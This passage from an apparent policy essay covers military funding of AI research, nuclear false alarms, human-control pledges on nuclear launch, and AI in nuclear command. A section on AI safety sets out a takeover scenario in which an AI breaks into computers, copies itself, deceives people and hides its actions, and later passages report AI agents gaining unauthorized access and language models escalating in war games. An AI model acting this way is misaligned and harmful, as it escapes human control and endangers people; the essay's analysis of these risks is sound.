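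Scientists can feel free while their funder gets the research it wants. *Department of Defense R&D in the University* found this in a study of all the Defense Department contracts active at Stanford on 9 February 1971. There were 96 research contracts, worth $12.6 million, and 15 development contracts, worth $1.5 million. The scientists saw themselves as searching objectively for truth and did not think their work was closely connected with the war in Indochina. The department, meanwhile, supported research to obtain capabilities that its planners expected to need. It didn't have to tell anyone what to find, because it could choose which applicants to fund and leave the rest of the university's research without its money.

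Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought scientists should take responsibility for this. He had become famous for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how seriously people took it. According to *A Computer and Its Man*, RAND's review of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wanted to show that computers should not do certain things and that people should not do certain kinds of research.

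Automatic speech recognition was one of Weizenbaum's examples. Lecture notes from the University of St Andrews list his reasons: a working system might cost too much even for a large hospital, the Navy might use it to control ships by voice, and governments might use it to monitor telephones. After McCarthy attacked Weizenbaum's book in a review, Weizenbaum defended what he had written about the speech project in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976). He had said that the project's chief sponsor saw it as "a long step toward a fully automated battlefield". He also cited a newspaper report from the previous year that the National Security Agency was using computers to sort through virtually all communications leaving the country except telephone calls. Weizenbaum inferred that the calls were excluded only because computers could not yet understand speech.

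Two days later, McCarthy (1976) defended the Defense Department in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* and wrote that the country had suffered from "the estrangement of scientists from defense". He was more worried that a movement to assess new technologies was trying to gain "power of approval over scientific work", and that Weizenbaum was helping it. Weizenbaum had called some research obscene, so McCarthy asked how a poor graduate student could be sure of not being guilty of obscene research.

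McCarthy also challenged Weizenbaum to a debate. He was willing to discuss whether the speech research was immoral, but preferred to leave out whether the Defense Department was good or bad. Their central disagreement was whether research could be judged apart from its sponsor. McCarthy thought it could, and accused Weizenbaum of discrediting ideas by associating them with the Pentagon. Weizenbaum considered the sponsor's plans evidence of how the research would be used.

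Weizenbaum put this most clearly nine years later in an interview with an MIT student newspaper, *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985). He said computers were "born to the military", since engineers had built the first ones to calculate the paths of shells, break codes and design military aircraft. He had no patience with colleagues who worked on computer vision and said they couldn't know whether it would heal patients or guide missiles. He thought that might be true in an ideal society, but that in the existing one the military use was perfectly obvious. He rejected the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, because it would equally excuse murder. He also thought most doctors would refuse to work on germ warfare even if somebody promised them useful medicines as a by-product.

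Speech recognition has become a fair test of the argument. Weizenbaum was right that governments would want it for surveillance. He was wrong about the cost, since the software now comes free with a phone, and many people use it to dictate messages or operate a computer without their hands. McCarthy told Aspray that he had suggested speech recognition himself, as a thesis topic for a student called Raj Reddy, so the idea did not start with the military in his laboratory. A scientist who knows what a sponsor wants can evidently predict something about how people will use the results, but not enough to decide whether the research is worth doing.

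American AI research is now overwhelmingly driven and funded by private companies for commercial purposes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, or at most $800 million in total. The federation puts current investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion, about 500 times as much. The comparison is rough, because it sets four companies' contracts against a whole industry's building costs, but it makes it hard to argue that frontier models exist because of military money. The objection about military funding probably still applies to a robotics start-up whose only large customer is an army, or to a university group that depends on defence grants.

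But a government can exert influence in other ways. The Pentagon adopted an "AI-First" strategy in January 2026. The federation says the strategy presents AI adoption as a race. Companies that want to sell to the military have a reason to build what it asks for, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed that it can punish a supplier that refuses.

China's official policy is to link civilian research with the armed forces. Under military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the 2010s, companies and universities are supposed to exchange technology with the military. American officials often cite the policy as a reason to treat all Chinese AI research as potentially military. The policy is good evidence of what the leadership wants, but the government set up a high-level commission in 2017 to bring its laboratories and army together, presumably because they were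 further apart than it wanted. The ChatBIT researchers also did not need the policy to get their model, which came from an American company's website.

The institutional objection is strongest against Independence. If states want more AI weapons, they will pay for different research and may put pressure on companies that won't cooperate, so the question of weapons affects the question of research whether scientists like it or not. The objection also shows that Compatibility can require sacrifices, but it doesn't refute Compatibility, because taking a defence grant is different from agreeing that a machine should decide whom to kill. And it doesn't clearly favour restrictions on research. If military demand distorts science, limiting AI weapons would reduce that demand, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues gave a similar reason for wanting such limits.

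### A dangerous system that nobody armed

The technical and institutional objections both assume that people will turn AI into weapons. Many researchers in AI safety, which studies how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, worry that a system could cause such harm without anyone turning it into a weapon. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that a sufficiently intelligent AI "won't stay confined to computers for long".

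In the scenario behind this argument, developers train a system that is better than people at planning, programming and persuasion, and it ends up pursuing a goal they didn't intend. It has internet access because it would be of little use without it. It breaks into other computers or copies itself onto them, and obtains money. It then hires or deceives people who can act in the physical world, such as the staff of a laboratory that makes DNA to order. If this can happen without anyone giving the system a weapon, keeping AI out of weapons does not make the research safe, because the danger comes from the system's abilities.

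Yudkowsky concluded that governments should halt large training runs indefinitely and worldwide, with "no exceptions, including for governments or militaries". He thought nuclear-armed countries should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop such runs. Others have asked for less drastic limits on frontier research. In 2023, Andrea Miotti proposed a treaty that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last at least until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement.

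Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in a paper included in the federation's report, compares a cap on computing power with nuclear safeguards. Physics determines roughly how much plutonium or enriched uranium a bomb needs, so inspectors know what quantity to look for. But no one can say how much computing power makes a model dangerous, because the data and the training method also matter.

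In 2026, AI agents gained unauthorized access to real computer systems several times, which makes the early steps of Yudkowsky's argument less speculative than when he wrote. Launching a missile would still be much harder than getting into an ordinary server. Sensitive military networks are often air-gapped, or disconnected from the internet, and people relay and carry out American launch orders. An outside AI system would have to get into the isolated network and then deceive officers trained to recognise false orders.

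That is real protection, but outsiders can't judge how complete it is. The federation notes that some components of the American nuclear command system already use AI, and that there are proposals to use commercial systems in its replacement. Even if the missiles are isolated, an AI system might affect a launch by feeding false information to the people who advise a president.

RAND, an American research institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined the most extreme version of the worry in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, explained it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only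 whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

In the nuclear scenario, they supposed that an AI system could somehow launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They concluded that humanity would most likely survive. People are too numerous and widely scattered for the explosions to reach them all, and the warheads could not irradiate all usable farmland. Even if the system aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

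The other scenarios were less comforting. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, with communities that cut themselves off as the main obstacle to extinction. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, but a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases, less than the weight of plastic produced in a year, would make the planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the RAND report concedes that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental" in this outcome.

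Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system could cause extinction only if it acquired that aim, gained control of the physical systems involved, persuaded people to help it and hid what it was doing, and kept operating after society had collapsed. Vermeer considers each scenario immensely difficult, but finds it plausible that somebody could build a system with all of these capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

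Vermeer's nuclear finding gives no reason to relax about AI in nuclear command. RAND was testing for the death of every human being, and a war that killed several billion people, which Vermeer calls cataclysmic, would fall short of that. If anything, the study as a whole strengthens the case for limiting frontier research, because the two routes to extinction it could not rule out involve pathogens and industrial gases, and both would remain open even if a government kept every missile under human control.

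Vermeer nevertheless rejects a shutdown of AI. He argues that people value its benefits too much to give them up "to avoid a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the dangerous gases, improve the monitoring of pandemics and invest in AI safety research. These measures fit his analysis because an AI system that cannot get control of a physical threat fails one of the four requirements. They would also help against human attackers. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that no one can list in advance every route that a system much cleverer than its makers might find. The RAND team examined three threats, and a system that had gained lasting power over governments would not need to kill everyone in one campaign. Studying warheads and pathogens also cannot settle how much benefit to give up for a small or unknown chance of extinction,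 because that is a question of values.

If the safety objection is right, Sufficiency is false, because the danger would remain even if every army renounced AI weapons. The objection doesn't affect Compatibility, and it even supports Independence, since someone who accepts it can call for limits on frontier training without having an opinion about drones.

### Four combinations

A person can want to restrict research, weapons use, both or neither, and the table gives at least one example of each position. Some of the examples fit imperfectly. Weizenbaum appealed to scientists' consciences more than to legislators. McCarthy opposed outside control of research and defended the Defense Department, but his reply to Weizenbaum does not discuss limits on weapons. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't defend AI weapons, and the worldwide halt to large training runs that it proposes would hamper some of them.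 The United States government restricts other countries' research rather than its own, by controlling exports of the equipment that AI needs.

| | Restrict weapons use | Do not restrict weapons use |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrict research** | Stuart Russell, who signed the 2015 letter for a ban on autonomous weapons and the 2023 letter for a pause in training. Weizenbaum, through refusal by scientists. | Yudkowsky in *Time*, who asked for a halt to large training runs and proposed no separate limit on weapons. The US government in part: export controls for rivals and an "AI-First" military at home, according to the Federation of American Scientists. |
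| **Do not restrict research** | The 2015 open letter, which asked for a ban on autonomous weapons and no limit on research. Klyman and Piliero come close, but want risk assessments for advanced models. | McCarthy, on research; he took no position on weapons limits in his 1976 reply. |

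## The case for keeping AI out of the nuclear launch decision

The case against letting an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon rests on some unusual features of nuclear war and on a person's ability to respond to an alarm in ways a machine probably can't.

### The argument step by step

Most users of AI can tolerate its mistakes because they can find and correct them. If a recognition program labels a bus as a truck, an engineer adds the picture to the training data and the next version does better. A system with authority to launch nuclear missiles would have to be right the first time, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile and the target country may fire back before anyone discovers the mistake.

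Designers couldn't train an AI for launch decisions on real nuclear missile attacks. The only nuclear attacks have been the two bombs that American aircraft dropped on Japan in August 1945, and no country has fired a nuclear missile at another. The designers would have to simulate attacks, so the system would learn what they expect an attack to look like.

Warning satellites have detected many real launches, including missile tests, space rockets and missiles in conventional wars, so a program could learn to recognise the heat of a rocket engine very well. But it would have no examples from which to learn to judge that a launch is the start of a nuclear war.

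A similar shortage limits testing. Suppose engineers want to be 95 percent confident that a system raises a false alarm on fewer than one day in 10,000. By a standard statistical rule, they would have to watch it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a single false alarm. They could run through simulated days much faster, but the result would be only as good as the simulation. They would also have to restart the count after every major change to the software.

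An adversary may also try to deceive the system. Researchers have repeatedly shown that changes too small for a person to notice can make a recognition program mislabel a picture. A country planning an attack would want to hide it. A country would have little reason to fake an attack of its own, since it would suffer the retaliation, but a terrorist group or a third country might fake one to start a war between two others. If launch were automatic, a convincing false signal would be enough. People can be deceived too, but someone who has stolen a copy of a program can privately test thousands of false signals on it until one works, which isn't possible with a human officer.

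The argument's last step is that a person can doubt an alarm for a reason nobody planned for. An officer can ask why the enemy would attack today, telephone a radar station, or notice that the numbers on the screen make no sense. Software can run checks too, but its designers have to think of them beforehand, or at least give it the information it needs. Most people are also terrified of starting a nuclear war. That fear makes an officer less likely to act on a false alarm, although it could make them hesitate during a real attack.

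The harm from such hesitation depends on the country. One with missile submarines hidden at sea can wait out an alarm and still retaliate, so it loses far less by doubting a real attack than by believing in a false one. Waiting is riskier for a country that expects a first strike to destroy its leaders or most of its missiles. The argument is therefore strongest for countries whose forces would survive an attack. It is also much weaker against software that could only delay or block a launch than against a machine that can start one.

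### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario got into the live missile warning computers. Screens showed a large Soviet missile attack at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, at the Pentagon, and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers dismissed the warning after checking with the satellite and radar operators, who saw no missiles.

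On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then hundreds. Bomber crews started their engines. But the count kept changing, the displays at other headquarters didn't match, and the sensors showed no missiles, so the officers stood the crews down. NORAD's computers constantly sent the other headquarters test messages showing zero missiles, and a faulty 46-cent chip had been replacing some of the zeros with twos.

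The Soviet case is the most famous. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for a new system of warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted the Americans would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the alarm because the satellites registered it as the flames of rocket engines.

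These cases support the argument to different degrees. In 1979 and 1980, officers rejected the alarms mainly by checking another source, which a well-designed program could also do, and probably faster. Petrov's reasoning would be harder to automate. Soviet programmers would have had to foresee a warning of only a handful of missiles and decide how the program should interpret it. They might have decided to treat it as real, because so few missiles could be an attempt to kill the country's leaders before the main attack.

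The three cases also don't establish that people reliably catch false alarms. Missing one might have led to a nuclear war, so any history written afterwards was likely to contain only successes. Petrov later said he had put the odds that the alarm was real at about even, and he thought a colleague with more conventional military training might have reported an attack. He also had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted such a report too.

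### How much an alarm proves

Petrov's instinct was sound because attacks are so rare that most alarms will be false, even from a very good warning system.

Suppose the probability of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000,000. A sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 days without an attack, or about once in 27 years.

Now imagine 100 million such days. Attacks occur on 100 of them, and the sensor detects 99. On the remaining days, nearly 100 million, it raises about 10,000 false alarms. So there are about 10,099 alarms, of which 99 are real, and the chance that any one of them is real is 99 divided by 10,099, or about 1 percent. The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

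chance that an alarm is real = (a × d) ÷ (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

Here a is the daily probability of an attack, d is the probability that the sensor detects an attack, and f is the probability of a false alarm on a day without an attack. Raising d from 99 to 100 percent would barely change the answer. The answer depends mainly on how a compares with f, and in this example false alarms are about a hundred times as common as attacks.

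Adding a second sensor helps greatly if it is independent, meaning that one sensor's mistakes don't make the other's more likely. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first. Both sensors detect about 98 of the 100 attacks. Each raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, so both do so on 1 day in 10,000 × 10,000, or 1 day in 100 million. That leaves 98 real double alarms and one false one, so a double alarm is real about 99 percent of the time. The American military relies on this effect when it looks for an attack with both satellites, which detect heat, and radars, which bounce radio waves off the missiles, a practice it calls "dual phenomenology".

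Most of this benefit disappears when the sensors share a source of error. The table is based on the assumption that some fraction of the false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors at once, such as a fault in a computer that handles data from both.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | False double alarms in 100 million days | Chance that a double alarm is real | A machine that launched on every double alarm would start a war by mistake about once in |
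|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99% | 270,000 years |
| 1 in 100 | 101 | 49% | 2,700 years |
| 1 in 10 | 1,001 | 9% | 270 years |
| All | 10,000 | 1% | 27 years |

If even one false alarm in a hundred has a common cause, a double alarm is about as informative as a coin toss.

The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had causes of this kind. The faults lay in the computers that carried or displayed the warnings, so adding more satellites and radars would not have prevented them. The officers got independent reports by bypassing the computers and asking the people who ran the sensors. An AI program that merges the data from every sensor could become a new common cause of failure. Separate programs could too if their makers trained them all on the same simulated attacks, because they might share the same blind spots.

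The calculation also helps explain what a person's background knowledge contributes. During a severe crisis, an officer might reasonably put the daily probability of an attack at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000,000. With the same single sensor, an alarm would be real about 91 percent of the time. September 1983 was a tense month. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner on September 1, killing 269 people, so Petrov had some reason to take an alarm seriously.

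But he also noticed that the alarm showed only five missiles. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with five or fewer missiles, while half of all false alarms would show that few. Even in the crisis, the chance that his alarm was real would fall from 91 percent to about 17 percent.

A computer can do this arithmetic better than any officer, but somebody has to supply the numbers, and nobody knows the probability of a nuclear attack on a particular day. If programmers set that probability for peacetime, the system may classify a real attack as a false alarm, and if they set it for a crisis, the system may treat almost any alarm as real. An officer has no better data, but can revise the estimate in response to something nobody thought to program, and can decide to wait. This is the best reason to keep a person in the decision, and it rests more on our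 ignorance of the risk than on the superiority of human judgement.

### What governments have promised

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise by nuclear powers, in a joint statement of principles for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep people in control of, and involved in, every action that is "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the decision itself. The American *Nuclear Posture Review* of the same year contains a similar commitment to keep a human in the loop.

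Britain made a narrower but more candid promise in its defence AI strategy, also from 2022. It promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. Britain thus explicitly left itself free to use AI in those systems, as long as its political leaders keep the launch decision.

The American government then tried to get other countries to adopt the wording. The first version of its political declaration on military AI, in February 2023, included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed that November did not. The declaration would not have been legally binding even with the sentence, so fear of a legal obligation can't explain the omission.

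China joined in November 2024 with a narrower promise. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House statement in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary included the same point. The two governments had held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva that May, but those talks were not believed to have covered nuclear decisions.

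This promise has some value, even though neither country was known to be planning to let a computer decide. Robert Daly, then at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, conceded that it might sound obvious, but in CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi* he called it the first kind of nuclear agreement that the United States had had with China. If each government fears that the other has automated its response, it may feel pressure to act sooner in a crisis. A public denial reduces that fear a little, though it would do so far more if either side could check the other's claim.

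Congress put a related principle into American law in December 2024. Section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The section also mentions the functioning of weapon systems and the validation of communications from command authorities, so it covers in some detail how an order is carried out, including the danger that software might pass on a forged one. But it is a statement of policy with no penalty for breaking it, and it does not cover how the president reaches the decision.

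Some members of Congress wanted a firmer rule, and in 2023 they introduced a bill that would have barred the government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. Congress didn't pass it. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills on human responsibility and human skills as the armed forces take up AI, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Those bills concern the armed forces in general, not just nuclear launch, and neither had passed by late November.

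States without nuclear weapons have asked for further commitments at the United Nations. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command, control and communications, and called for human control over these systems. More than 110 states voted for it, more than 40 abstained, and fewer than ten voted against, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France.

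Three of those four had already promised human control in 2022, so they more likely objected to the resolution's scope than to the principle alone. A government willing to say that its leader will make the decision may still not want the General Assembly discussing its secret warning computers and communication links. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, so the vote did not change what any nuclear power may do, but it showed that the nuclear powers prefer to set the terms of their own promises.

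### The Shenzhen understanding

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping extended the subject to all military AI, but in less definite terms, when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described their agreement in a CNBC interview, reported by Reuters and republished in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Using the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" or "SI", he said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

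These two formulas differ in scope. A rule for "any military decisions" would cover a drone's choice of which tank to hit. A rule for "major military actions" would not cover that choice, but would at least forbid an AI system from starting a war. The American government is unlikely to have accepted the wider rule. On 30 September, as Frudd notes, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Both formulas would cover a nuclear launch, which is a major military action by any reasonable definition. But Bessent didn't mention nuclear weapons when he described the agreement on AI. In the same interview, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), he listed the growth of nuclear arsenals as another topic the leaders had discussed.

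"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". An officer can be involved in what an automated system does by starting it hours earlier, or by watching a screen without enough time to intervene. Biden and Xi had promised human control, but only over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The interviewer asked Bessent how the United States could work with China on such limits while trying to beat it in AI. He answered that these were very different matters, and that the agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human being had "nothing to do with competition". He said the United States was ahead in the AI race and had to stay ahead, because American laboratories were the best defence against attacks that used "dangerous" Chinese models.

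Bessent separated AI development from weapons use on behalf of a government that wants as much development as possible. His position is consistent, just as it was consistent for Cold War rivals to agree on rules for incidents at sea. The administration acted on both parts of this position in the same week. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department issued new rules restricting China's remote access to advanced chips, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) notes.

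Military competition may weaken the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, notes in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. An army that competes on speed has a reason to shorten or remove the steps at which people decide. Liao warns that commanders under wartime pressure could rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make.

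The two presidents do not seem to have attempted such a definition. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on AI, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). He was speaking of AI in general, so he and Xi may have discussed military uses in more detail. Still, nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

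VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. China's state news agency, Xinhua, published an account of the meeting the same day, 杨 and 王's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026). In it, Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against the safety risks of AI, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account presents this as Xi's view of what the countries should do, and doesn't mention an agreement, military decisions or nuclear weapons. It also reports that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as a field for more cooperation.

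Xi's sentence in the Chinese account is compatible with the agreement Bessent described, because an AI system that launched missiles on its own would clearly not be under human control. But China has not publicly committed itself to Bessent's version, and it could deny having accepted a rule about "major military actions" without contradicting its own account. For nuclear weapons, the 2024 promise remains firmer than this agreement, since both governments put it in writing and it specifies the decision that must stay with people.

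Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a separate meeting that day, and the three leaders issued a written declaration. The declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has four short points and does not mention AI. The last point reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The leaders gave no date for the dialogue, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

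The three countries could use the promised dialogue to discuss AI in nuclear forces, and they have few other places to do so. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). China, with more than 600 warheads, has resisted talks on warhead numbers because the United States and Russia probably hold over 5,000 each. A rule about who decides to launch would not limit China's warheads, so it may be easier to agree on.

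### Warning, assessment and advice

Suppose a machine-learning program removes the radar tracks it classifies as false. Another program combines the remaining tracks with satellite data and estimates a 97 percent chance that an attack is under way. A language model then drafts three options for the president and ranks retaliation first. With only minutes to decide, the president chooses retaliation, and officers transmit the order. A human has made the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Biden and Xi promised, but software has shaped nearly everything the president knew when making it.

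The promise of 2024 doesn't cover the stages before the decision, and section 1638 covers them only where forged or corrupted communications are concerned. Bessent's formula could cover them if a warning counts as a "military decision", but nobody has said that it does. The statement by the United States, Britain and France comes closest, because it refers to actions "critical to informing" the decision. But the three governments haven't published a list of the actions they consider critical, and an officer who glances at the output of a filter is arguably "involved" in it. They promised only to keep people in these stages, which doesn't rule out using AI there too.

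This gap matters because the argument for human control depends on a person's ability to doubt. Petrov could doubt the satellite warning because he knew how many missiles it reported and that radar had detected nothing. If a program had given him only a figure of 97 percent, he would have had much less to reason with. A president who receives a polished summary is in a similar position. People also tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which is known as automation bias. An adviser program could also have faults of its own. In some experiments, language models playing national leaders in war games have chosen to escalate.

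A stricter promise would have to protect people's ability to question a warning. Governments could promise to keep at least one warning channel free of machine learning, so that a software flaw could not corrupt every source at once. They could also require that officers can see the original sensor data, and that anyone briefing the president say which parts of the assessment came from a program. These rules would still allow a state to use AI elsewhere in its nuclear forces and to do AI research. But they would be hard to write into a treaty, since each country would have to reveal something about how its warning system works.

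A complete ban on AI in warning would be harder to defend. In the invented example, a single alarm was real about 1 percent of the time. If an AI filter cut false alarms to a tenth without missing more attacks, an alarm would be real about 9 percent of the time, and a country would face a false alarm once in 270 years instead of once in 27. This arithmetic supports letting a good AI system help with warning, even though it also counts against letting one launch. The filter's value would depend on how often it erred at the same time as the other sensors, and none of the existing promises requires a government to measure this.

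## The case for more automation in nuclear forces

Most people who want more AI in nuclear forces want it for warning, planning and advice, and would leave the launch decision to a person. A few want a machine that could retaliate by itself if the president were dead or had no time left to decide. The arguments for these two proposals have little in common, and someone can accept AI advice without becoming any more willing to accept an automatic launch.

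### AI that informs while people decide

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on cyber policy, makes the most careful case for a middle course in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. He treats machine learning as just another way to program a computer. Nuclear forces use computers everywhere, so they could also use AI almost anywhere, from finishing a clerk's sentence in a report to ordering a launch. Lin thinks nobody could object to the clerk's software and that AI launch orders are absurd. For everything in between, he offers five principles:

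- People remain the most important element of nuclear command and control.
- Nobody can judge the risks of AI apart from the rest of a country's nuclear posture. For example, a country that gave up its missile silos would no longer have to launch those missiles before an attack destroyed them, so a mistaken warning would be less dangerous.
- Countries probably won't agree on limits, because inspectors can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running, and a cheat can disguise the code.
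- Each country can still reduce the risks from its own AI by choosing carefully where to use it.
- AI can strengthen human control. The United States continuously checks the people who handle its nuclear weapons for problems such as debt, drug use and misconduct, and software could flag cases for a person to review.

The benefits are easiest to see in intelligence work. Luke O'Brien, a weapons analyst who opposes automatic launch, gives an example in *Whither Skynet?* (2019). In 1962, intelligence photographs showed the Soviet cargo ship Aleksandrovsk loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. CIA analysts didn't connect the photographs until January 1963. Meanwhile, American commanders were planning to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing what the ship had probably delivered. A program that matched the photographs in time could have warned them,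 and an analyst could have checked the match by looking at the photographs.

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, would also use AI to predict what an enemy will do. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he proposes that the Pentagon build models of Chinese decision-making from profiles of individual leaders, China's assumed objectives and the forces on each side. Planners could then ask what China would do if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. Peters's hypothetical forecast gives a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on the Guam base and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. A commander ordered by the president to carry out a nuclear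 strike could also ask which option was most likely to end the war. People would still make every decision, using the forecast as one input.

Lin's fourth principle comes with six conditions that make a use of AI less risky, and Peters seems to have chosen a hard case by those conditions. The table compares his proposal with predictive maintenance. Lin places maintenance at the safe end and warns against using AI to judge intent. The other entries are based on what each job involves.

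| Condition | Predicting which missile part will fail | Predicting China's reaction to a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | Usually | No |
| Companies already do something similar | Yes, for aircraft | Not closely |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | In peacetime planning; perhaps not in a crisis |
| Someone can check the output against the facts | Yes, by inspecting the part | Only after the strike |
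| Work can continue if the AI fails | Yes, on a fixed schedule | Yes, with human analysts |
| Something else can limit the damage from a failure | Yes, routine inspections | Doubtful once the strike has happened |

The best objection to Peters concerns the fourth condition. Suppose the real chance of a nuclear strike on Guam is 20 percent and the model puts it at 10. By standard statistical methods, someone would need data from about 85 comparable crises to have a good chance of detecting the error, and there has never been one. Peters writes that if AI models can predict enemy reactions better than people can, "it's irresponsible not to use them", but nobody can find out whether they can. He cites an experiment at King's College London in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated conflicts, so a model might also overestimate how likely an enemy is to escalate.

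Human experts have no record of such crises to learn from either, and a general's hunch is no easier to test. Peters's model could therefore reasonably be used to suggest possibilities that the staff had overlooked. The percentages are the dangerous part, because a commander may give "2 percent" more weight than an adviser's "probably not", though little evidence supports either.

Lin sees a similar danger of false confidence in warning systems. He thinks an AI program that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic training tape imitates everything the sensors would show. A program that took its data directly from the satellites and radars, rather than from the computer running the tape, could have avoided the mistake.

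### The Soviet system for retaliating without its leaders

The proposal to automate retaliation starts from a weakness in deterrence. A country deters a nuclear attack by convincing its enemies that it would strike back. It can hide its missiles in submarines or spread them among silos, but the crews still need an order, and only a few people can give one. An enemy that expects to kill those people, or cut them off from their forces, may decide it can attack and escape retaliation.

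The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to remove that hope. West Hawaii Today (2012) credits Colonel Valery Yarynich with getting the troubled project to work and reports that the system went on combat duty in 1985. Perimeter used command missiles, rockets that would transmit launch orders to the ordinary nuclear missiles.

In the usual account, someone in authority first had to switch Perimeter on. Its sensors then monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as tremors, radiation and changes in air pressure. If they found any, the system checked its links to the General Staff. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, if the links were working and there was no further sign of attack for between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down, on the assumption that officials were alive to give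 orders. If the links were down, it gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker, perhaps a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer.

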